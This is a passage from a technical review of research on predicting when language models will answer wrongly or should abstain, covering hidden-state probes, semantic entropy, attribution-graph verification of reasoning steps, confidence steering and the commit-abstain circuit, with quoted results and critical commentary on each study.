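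On the school word problems, the probe's predictions were close to chance. The same probe worked on sums such as 5 plus 2, so arithmetic itself can't be the reason. The word problems need several steps, and success may depend on how the model carries them out. Training the probe on more trivia questions didn't improve its performance on word problems. On factual questions, about 160 labelled examples were enough for a good probe, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

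Hidden states carry information about success in mathematics, although a probe trained on trivia does not detect it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on mathematics problems, again using only states from before the model writes anything. The probes had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.85 for three small Qwen models. This suggests that the direction separating right from wrong answers in mathematics differs from the one for trivia. An operator therefore needs labelled examples of the kinds of question the system will face.

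Longer reasoning makes the outcome harder to predict from the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. Its accuracy rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. But the network reached only 0.67 at the middle level, so it isn't a dependable fix.

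A probe can also give a wrong answer a high score. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers about birth years was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The high score seems to reflect the model's rough information about when he lived. Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know" when the prompt hadn't suggested it, and those questions had very low scores. The direction may therefore track something like confidence, which is usually higher when an answer is right.

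### Before, during and after the answer

A question-only probe can trigger abstention before the model generates an answer, but it cannot use information from the answer itself. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on the hidden states at the end of the question and the end of the answer in Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the answer-state probe had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.63 for the question-state probe. On BBH, a set of general reasoning tasks, the figures were 0.92 and 0.81.

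These figures come from a model fine-tuned so that both states would predict correctness. Fine-tuning added 0.12 to the answer probe's score on MedQA and at most 0.04 to the question probe's. Without it, the answer probe would have scored about 0.71 and the question probe around 0.6, so the answer state would still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

The gap is narrower on BBH because the wording of its questions is a better predictor of whether the model will answer correctly. A classifier given only the question text had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH but 0.53 on MedQA. Whether the model gets a medical question right depends more on whether it has learned a particular fact, which is hard to predict from the wording.

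In HARISSA, the model first answers directly. If the answer probe's estimate is too low, the model reasons at length and answers again, and if the new estimate is also too low, the question goes to a person. On MedQA, Alkiek and colleagues deferred 8.7% of the questions this way and avoided 32% of the wrong answers. The model was right on 85.7% of the questions before any deferral, so slightly more than half of the deferred answers would have been wrong. Selective risk falls from 14.3% to about 10.7%, so about one in nine of the answers the model still gives is wrong.

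The answer probe also did better than outside signals at the same deferral rate. When the system used the answer probe to defer 10% of BBH questions, it gave wrong answers to 4.9% of all questions, compared with 7.6% when it deferred the answers whose wording had the lowest probability under the model. Across three question sets and two hardware settings, the answer probe did best in five of six comparisons.

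Its probabilities are hard to compare across models, however. When they ran four sizes of Qwen on every MedQA question and kept the answer with the highest estimated probability of being correct, accuracy was only 1.3 points higher than the largest model's. Picking a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have gained 7 points. They had calibrated each probe on one model size, so an estimate of 0.8 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

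Researchers can also apply a probe while the model is still reasoning. The probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives a new probability of success after each step, without sampling extra answers. However, according to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), early hidden states add little to predictions of correctness across questions once question difficulty is taken into account, though they still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

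In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning on mathematics problems and had it write a question about its current step for a "teacher", usually a copy of the same model. Before the teacher replied, a small neural network probe used the hidden states from just before and just after the model wrote the question to predict how often the model would go on to reach the right answer. They report Brier scores, where lower is better, from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. An appendix gives much weaker scores of 0.197 and 0.195 for these models, and 0.209 for the model between them in size. All of these scores are better than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%, so the probe is informative, but the discrepancy makes the lower scores hard to rely on. The appendix also shows that the probe's score correlates only weakly with correctness, with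 rank correlations from 0.24 to 0.33.

Detecting doubtful solutions was much easier than repairing them. Luo and colleagues combined the probe with a separate model that grades reasoning steps, and 51% of the solutions they flagged together were wrong. After the model generated its questions and rewrote the doubtful steps, accuracy on those solutions rose by only 0.22 percentage points. Solutions that had been reliably wrong improved, but some that had been reliably right got worse. Passing such cases to a person may help more than asking the model to try again.

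### The path of the hidden states

A hidden state captures one moment, whereas reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, measured how hidden states move over the whole course of the reasoning. They cut each trace into blocks of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each block. At each layer, this gives a path of N points, h₁ to h_N. The drift u is the straight line from the first point to the last, and the steps v are the moves between neighbouring points. They computed three signals and averaged each over the layers:

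- net change = ‖u‖ / N, the distance from start to finish divided by the number of blocks;
- cumulative change = Σ‖v‖, the total distance travelled;
- aligned change = the average cosine between each step v and the drift u, which is 1 if every step heads straight for the end point.

For example, a path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has a drift of length 5 and steps of length 3 and 4. Its net change is 5/3, its cumulative change is 7, and its aligned change is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.7.

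The model's hidden states tended to follow shorter, straighter paths when its answer was correct. Across three reasoning models and three sets of problems, the mean AUROC was 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change (with less movement taken as a sign of correctness) and 0.73 for aligned change. These signals need no training, but using them requires knowing whether a high or low value of each indicates a correct answer.

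Trace length could account for part of this. Cumulative change is a sum over blocks, so it tends to grow with trace length, and net change is divided by the number of blocks. Aligned change also depends on length. If a path took equally long steps in unrelated directions, its average cosine would be 1/√(N − 1), which shrinks as the trace gets longer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* notes that longer solutions are also wrong more often, so a measure of length would have some predictive value by itself.

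The outside signals in the comparison were also weak. Vilas and colleagues computed three measures from the output probabilities at the start of the final answer, and their mean AUROCs were between 0.44 and 0.59. Those measures use one point in the output and leave out the thousands of probabilities before it. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small network on only the model's confidence at each token, without its hidden states or the text. The network separated right from wrong traces better than a simple average of confidence near the end, and the most informative stretch was usually close to the end of the reasoning. A fair test of hidden-state paths would include a baseline like this.

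### Semantic entropy and the answers it misses

To compute semantic entropy, Phillips and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used a second language model to group them, putting two answers together if each implied the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

If seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.61 (with natural logarithms). If all ten mean Lyon, it is zero, the lowest possible value, even if the right answer is Paris.

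They compared semantic entropy with a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the end of the question. For each of three benchmarks they used 1,000 questions, with 700 for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. They also fitted a combined score, a second logistic regression that takes the probe's estimate and the entropy as its two inputs. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

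| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Neither signal is better for every model. Their rank correlation was between 0.34 and 0.54, so each carries information that the other lacks. With only 150 test questions, differences of two or three hundredths could easily be due to chance.

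Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the probe with semantic entropy generally helps. Across four models and three benchmarks, however, the combination had a higher AUROC than the probe alone in all twelve cases but beat semantic entropy alone in only five. The largest drop from semantic entropy alone was for Ministral on MedicalQA, a hard medical benchmark, where AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628.

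The way they fitted the combination may explain some of these losses. They trained it on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on questions it was trained on, so the combination would give the probe too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but expect it to be mild. Fitting the combination on new questions would avoid it but would require more labels.

### Why a good AUROC can miss a strict target

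AUROC weights every pair of one right and one wrong answer equally, so it can stay high even when a few wrong answers get the highest scores.

Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A score ranks 4 wrong answers highest, then all 60 right ones, then the other 36 wrong ones. Each right answer ranks above 36 of the 40 wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.90. But the system must show the 4 wrong answers before any right ones. Its lowest possible selective risk is therefore 4/64, or 6.25%, so no threshold meets a 5% target.

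Another score ranks 30 right answers at the top and the remaining 70 answers at random. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but a model that uses it to decide when to abstain can answer 30% of the questions without error.

Phillips and colleagues used target calibration error to measure how well a system meets its target error rates. For each target from 5% to 30%, they chose the threshold that let the system answer the most questions while keeping the error rate on the 150 threshold-setting questions within the target. They then measured the error rate on the test questions. Target calibration error is the average gap between the target and the measured error rate, so a value of 0.05 means the system missed by five percentage points on average. An error rate below the target also counts as a miss, so the measure doesn't show whether a system was too risky or too cautious.

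On TriviaQA, the measure often disagreed with AUROC:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.215 | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

For Qwen, the combined score had the best AUROC of the three but the worst target calibration error. For Gemma, semantic entropy and the probe had the same AUROC, but semantic entropy missed its targets by almost three times as much. That last figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.149 across resamples of the test questions.

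On biomedical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered Ministral's AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791, but it improved the risk-coverage curve and brought the error rate closer to the target levels. The probe had moved some confidently wrong answers away from the top of the confidence ranking.

No score can make up for a model that is usually wrong. On MedicalQA, the four models were right on only 17% to 23% of the questions, and even the best result missed its targets by about 20 points on average. A threshold tuned on 150 questions can also miss its target because those questions happened to be easier than the next ones, so a strict target needs a certified threshold.

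### What each signal costs

A probe adds almost no computation to running a model. The model already computes its hidden states, and a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers. A probe that uses only the question needs a single forward pass, so the system can abstain before the model generates any text. Semantic entropy, as Phillips and colleagues used it, requires generating ten extra answers and comparing them to group them by meaning.

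*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from one hidden state, so sampling is needed only during training and nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. These probes carried over to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but performed worse than methods that use ten times as much compute.

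A semantic entropy probe has the same weakness as semantic entropy. If the model repeats one wrong answer ten times, the probe learns to predict low entropy for that question. On TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.745 for these probes, compared with 0.801 for the correctness probe and 0.826 for semantic entropy.

Yao and colleagues argue that grouping sampled answers by meaning isn't suited to errors where a single character makes the answer dangerous, such as misreading a speed limit of 50 mph as 60. They trained separate probes on the layers of two vision-language models and combined the best five by voting. This improved the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain by an average of 7.6% over the best other method.

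Simple output measures can also perform nearly as well as a probe with very little computation. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a related task, predicting which groups of physics questions make a model sensitive to misleading shortcuts. A baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's output had an AUROC of 0.727, and the hidden-state probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher. With only 135 groups of questions, that difference could be due to chance. The probe had a better Brier score than the baseline but a higher calibration error.

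Most of the work of building a correctness probe comes before deployment. Someone has to collect and label answers, then repeat the process for each new kind of question. Labels are easy to obtain for arithmetic but expensive when an expert has to judge each answer. Phillips and colleagues used a language model to label the answers, which is cheap, but the probe then learns the model's labelling mistakes too.

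A probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, which in practice usually means having the weights. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return text and sometimes a few token probabilities. An operator using such a service can still sample several answers to the same question and compute semantic entropy, which requires only text. If the service returns the 20 most likely tokens at each step with their probabilities, the operator can also use the method of Liu and colleagues, but that again requires labelled answers.

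## Circuits that accompany errors and abstentions

Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of error in a model's circuits, the parts that work together on a particular task. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, judges one written reasoning step at a time.

### From a reasoning step to a score

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token. MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things.

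Zhao and colleagues first replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network they trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the same input. It computes

f = TopK(W₁x + b₁), output = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the vector entering the MLP and f is a list of features. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the model studied, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, x has 4,096 entries and f has 131,072, of which at most 128 are active at once. Because so few are active, a person can sometimes work out what a feature represents, such as multiplication.

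Next they run the modified model to the end of a reasoning step and trace backwards from its predictions for the next token. This produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens, and each edge measures how much one node contributed to another. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, apply the method to computer code and give the weight of the edge from node i to node j as

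w_ij = a_i × (r_j · J o_i)

where a_i is the activation of node i, o_i is the vector it writes, J describes how the layers in between pass that vector on, and r_j is the direction that node j responds to. If a_i is 3 and the part in brackets is 0.5, the weight is 1.5. The calculation holds the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values for this input. Everything else is then linear, so contributions add up. Separate error nodes hold whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

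They then prune the graph to the parts that carry most of the influence on the output (80%, for example) and summarise it in a fixed set of numbers. These include the number of active features, their average and maximum activation, their spread across layers, the length of the shortest path from input to output, and the graph's density, which is the share of possible edges that exist. Five nodes allow 20 directed edges, so a five-node graph with four edges has a density of 0.2. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the step is wrong.

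### How well the graph predicts errors

The tests covered arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false) and the school word problems in GSM8K. For the expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only when a program and a larger language model agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model's labels alone. They discarded every step after the first mistake, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

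| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC, circuit method | AUROC, best other method | Right steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% |

The last column matters most for abstention. Of every 1,000 GSM8K steps, 66 are wrong and 934 are right. A threshold that catches 63 of the wrong steps also flags 744 of the right ones, so only about one in 13 flagged steps is wrong. The system keeps the other 193 steps, about three of which are wrong. Selective risk falls from 6.6% to 1.7%, but coverage drops to 19%.

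Correct solutions are even more likely to be rejected than correct steps, because one flagged step is enough to withhold the answer. If flags on different steps were independent, a correct three-step solution would pass less than 1% of the time on GSM8K and about a quarter of the time on arithmetic. An operator could raise coverage by accepting more missed errors, but on word problems the signal is too weak for a strict rule.

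In all three tasks, the best other method used only the model's output scores. Probes on the hidden states did badly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56. On Boolean logic and GSM8K, the logistic regression probe worked best on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so it detected little beyond the wording of the step. The probes in the previous section did much better on other tasks, so these results probably understate what a good probe could do.

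The shape of the graph also contributes less than the method's name suggests. On arithmetic, removing the measures of shape, such as density, lowered AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics on individual features lowered it to 0.883. Removing another group of inputs, which includes the probability of the top next token (an outside signal), lowered it to 0.896. Most of the advantage therefore comes from inside the model, mainly from which features are active and how strongly.

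### Other tasks and the cost of a graph

Errors in different tasks leave different patterns. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.570 on GSM8K, below the 0.626 of the best output score, and one trained on Boolean logic did worse than chance (0.444). A classifier trained on all three tasks reached 0.706 on GSM8K and 0.905 on arithmetic, but only 0.652 on Boolean logic. It had seen labelled steps from every task, so these results are little evidence of how well it would work on a new one.

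He and colleagues found much the same pattern in code. They had a small model, Gemma 2 2B, write short programs, and GPT-4o labelled each line right or wrong. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. When they trained it on one language and tested it on another, AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. The classifier still always beat a baseline that used the highest output probability, which is why they describe the generalization as robust, but that baseline was close to chance.

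Attribution graphs can also show how a model uses documents. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B retrieved passages along with each question and compared the graphs of 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three benchmarks. The graphs of right answers had longer chains of influence, more connections and less dependence on a single hub. When the passages mixed useful and distracting text, wrong answers drew more on words that matched the passages and less on the question.

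Their classifier was 11.5% more accurate on average than asking the model whether its answer was correct, but it was trained on 500 labelled answers per benchmark, while the model assessed itself without any training. Neither Guo and colleagues nor He and colleagues compared their graphs with a trained probe, so it is unclear how much the graphs add to what a probe could detect in the same model with much less computation.

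The difference in computation is large. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text with 32 high-end graphics processors, and every reasoning step then needs its own graph. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), building a graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. At that rate, checking a ten-step solution from the larger model would take 10 to 20 minutes. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a scientific tool and consider it too computationally demanding for checking answers in practice.

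### Repairing a wrong step

The extra work gives researchers a specific component to test, which an ordinary probe doesn't. When asked to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)), Llama correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98, and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the second step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues reran the model with that feature set to zero, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

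In another case, the model had evaluated (-(5+(4*9))) as −42, and it gave the correct −41 after they amplified a multiplication feature. He and colleagues similarly suppressed one feature to correct a faulty line in a binary search program.

These experiments show that the features affected those particular steps, but not that the classifier's statistics identify the cause of errors in general. A person had to choose the feature and decide whether to weaken or strengthen it, and Zhao and colleagues give no success rate over a larger set of errors.

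The repairs illustrate the difference between a signal that is readable and one that the model causally uses. A signal is readable if an outside procedure can use it to predict whether an answer is right. The model causally uses a signal if changing the signal changes what the model does. A readable signal is enough for an operator who sets a threshold on a score, but an operator who lets the model decide when to say "I don't know" depends on the signals the model uses.

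### Whether models act on their own confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this in four phases. They used 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, each rewritten with four answer options, one of them correct.

In the first phase, models had to pick one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and used other questions to rescale it to match accuracy. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

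GPT-4o gained little from abstaining so often. It was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer all of them and on 69.1% of those it answered when it could abstain. An outside rule could probably have done much better with the same confidence score, which had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. Suppose the score ranked the 637 right and 363 wrong answers from the first phase equally well. If an operator kept the 434 most confident answers, as many as GPT-4o gave, at most 81 could be wrong, because any more would push AUROC below 0.90. At least 81% would then be right. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

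The third phase tested causation by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states as it runs. Kumaran and colleagues chose 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B was right and strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it was right but the preference was weak. The difference between the average hidden states of the two groups gave a "high confidence" direction. They added or subtracted it on 500 other questions:

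| Steering | Questions on which the model abstained | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | not given |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

The direction clearly has a causal effect on abstention. But accuracy differed by only 5.5 points while coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, so steering changed how often the model abstained much more than how well it chose which questions to answer.

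Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This split is hard to interpret because their measure of the shift partly describes the outcome it is supposed to explain. The measure includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains exactly when that option is the most probable.

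In the last phase, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it also abstained when its confidence was above the threshold. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. An operator therefore can't set a tolerable error rate just by writing it into the prompt.

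Gemma's abstentions also appear to depend on its confidence rather than on information about whether its answer is right. A linear probe on its hidden state just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in its confidence. The same state predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the confidence score itself (0.62). In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for the output probability, although it predicted correctness less well than the output probability did.

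Training can strengthen the link between internal uncertainty and behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* describes training Llama 3.1 8B to choose between answering and delegating. The training also made the model's stated confidence track its uncertainty better, even though the training examples contained no confidence ratings. Intervening on the relevant directions changed the model's confidence reports but left its accuracy largely intact.

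### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind this decision in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the task is to recognise questions that have no answer, for instance because a passage lacks the necessary fact. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token:

margin = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

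Abstention tokens start phrases such as "Unsure" or "Don't know". A positive margin favours answering, and the margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin.

The margin is a sum of contributions from every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) and every MLP, plus a constant. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each one's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. A component counts as promoting commitment, that is, answering, if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting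 abstention if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open. The gates of most components follow the pressure. The remaining components form the circuit, which has a median size of 5.2% of all components.

The components that promote committing to an answer tend to sit in earlier layers. Evidence for abstaining appears in later layers and is often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that has already built up. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B answered with a final margin of +3.25, even though late components had pushed towards abstention.

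Interventions support part of this account. Moderately amplifying the abstention components reduced the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of abstaining on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. An operator could get a similar trade-off by moving a threshold. Removing the commitment components caused far more switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), although it should have made the models more cautious. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, so "commitment-promoting" is at best a partial description of what they do.

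Reading the circuit from outside worked better than amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components. These are the mean AUROCs over ten models and three benchmarks:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's own margin | 0.782 |
| Network on an equal number of components outside the circuit | 0.757 |
| HaMI, a detector trained on full hidden states | 0.838 |
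| Network on the circuit | 0.864 |

The network cut wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore held information about answerability that they didn't fully use when deciding whether to abstain. Most of this information was available without finding the circuit, since HaMI came within 0.026. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so these results don't bear directly on them.

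### Reading a direction and pushing along it

The direction a probe uses to predict errors may not work well for steering. Suppose, as an invented example, that one entry of a hidden state is the concept plus noise, and a second entry is almost the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise. But changing the second entry doesn't affect the concept, so part of the change made by steering along the probe's direction has no effect on the concept.

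Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states with and without a concept, Σ describes how the states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, as the probe in the example does, while a very large λ leaves just Δμ. The researchers scaled each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

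For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. But in all three models, steering worked best along directions closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along Δμ. A direction can therefore detect a property very well but steer the model poorly, so a failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction doesn't make the probe a bad basis for abstention.

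Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They asked each question once in the normal way and sampled five more answers. When all six answers were wrong, they classed the error as uncertain if no more than two samples repeated the first answer, and confident if at least four did. The table gives the rise in abstentions, in percentage points.

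| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Steering in a random direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 1 to 9 points, so most of the effect comes from the specific direction chosen. But steering mainly prevents errors that an operator could also catch by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. It leaves almost all confident errors in place.

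## Whether internal signals say more than question difficulty

A probe might predict errors only by detecting hard questions, which a classifier can often do from the text alone. In that case, we could learn nothing about the model's computation from the probe's score.

A score that reflects only question difficulty can still help predict which answers are right. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while it gets 50% of the hard half right. A score that separates the halves perfectly, but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either half, has an AUROC of 0.74. Many probes do no better. Using this score to answer only the easy half cuts selective risk from 30% to 10%. The score can't reduce the risk further, because it doesn't indicate which answers to the easy questions are wrong.

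Researchers test whether an internal signal reflects more than question difficulty by comparing it with features of the question's text or with a probe on another model's hidden states. They also test whether the signal can separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Features of the question

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave questions to a sentence encoder with only 23 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer them correctly. An encoder this small stores few facts, so it mostly picks up simple properties such as topic and question type. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of a probe on Llama's own hidden states, first on topics that appeared in training and then on new ones.

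| Question set | Encoder, same topics | Probe, same topics | Encoder, new topics | Probe, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka (short facts) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, the encoder came close to the probe because Llama's accuracy varies sharply by topic. Faulty labels add to the effect. If a dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it marks other correct answers as wrong, and a classifier can learn which topics have this problem. Both scores fell on new topics, but the probe kept an advantage. Llama's output probability, an outside signal, did slightly better than the probe when Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word. Its AUROC was 0.73 on new ParaRel topics and 0.76 on new Mintaka topics.

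Probes can also use dates as a shortcut. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that mix easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe can do well on them by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Adding questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong breaks the link between recent dates and wrong answers. Detectors of unanswerable questions need similar controls, since the wording alone can reveal that a question is unanswerable.

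Length is another strong baseline. In one evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a simple length rule beat both hidden-state probes in all 20 runs. But surface features don't always work well. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier that used 202 surface features had an AUROC of only 0.585 when predicting whether a model's second answer would be right.

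The most demanding baseline uses everything available outside the model. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states added to a baseline that combined the question, the answer, the output probabilities and the agreement between samples. One task was to name entries in a catalogue of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.989, and adding hidden states raised it by only 0.002. Hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.944. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier missing from the catalogue, so the identifier alone was almost enough to determine the label.

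Hidden states added more on multiple-choice questions, raising AUROC from 0.820 to 0.849 for Qwen and from 0.747 to 0.806 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's answers often included an explanation of the choice, and Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included that explanation. A probe's AUROC alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the probe would improve a system that already uses outside signals.

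### Probes on another model

A small encoder may miss signs of difficulty that a larger model would detect. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses other language models as the baseline. It distinguishes public information in a hidden state, such as the question's topic, which is available to any model that reads the question, from private information, which is specific to one model, such as whether it has retrieved the relevant fact. The paper calls private information "privileged knowledge" when it predicts correctness.

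Researchers tested whether a model has privileged knowledge of its own correctness by recording which questions it answered correctly and training several probes to predict those results. One probe used the model's own hidden states at the end of the question. The others used the hidden states of different models reading the same question. If the model has privileged knowledge, the first probe should be more accurate than the others.

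Earlier work had found that models have no advantage in predicting whether their own answers are right. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen 2.5 72B predicted whether Llama 3 70B was right better than Llama itself did. Ashuach and colleagues got a similar result on their full test sets. On mathematics, probes on other models predicted a model's correctness as well as its own probe did. On factual questions, only Gemma 2 9B's own probe had a clear advantage, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best for predicting other models' results, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

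The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding privileged knowledge. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe on model B's hidden states that perfectly predicted whether B was right would therefore also be right about model A on about 80% of the factual questions, even if it contained no information about A.

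They therefore tested the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. They reused the earlier probes, which were trained on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could predict whether B was right and reverse the prediction. The table gives the AUROC of each model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. The first three columns are factual question sets.

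| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

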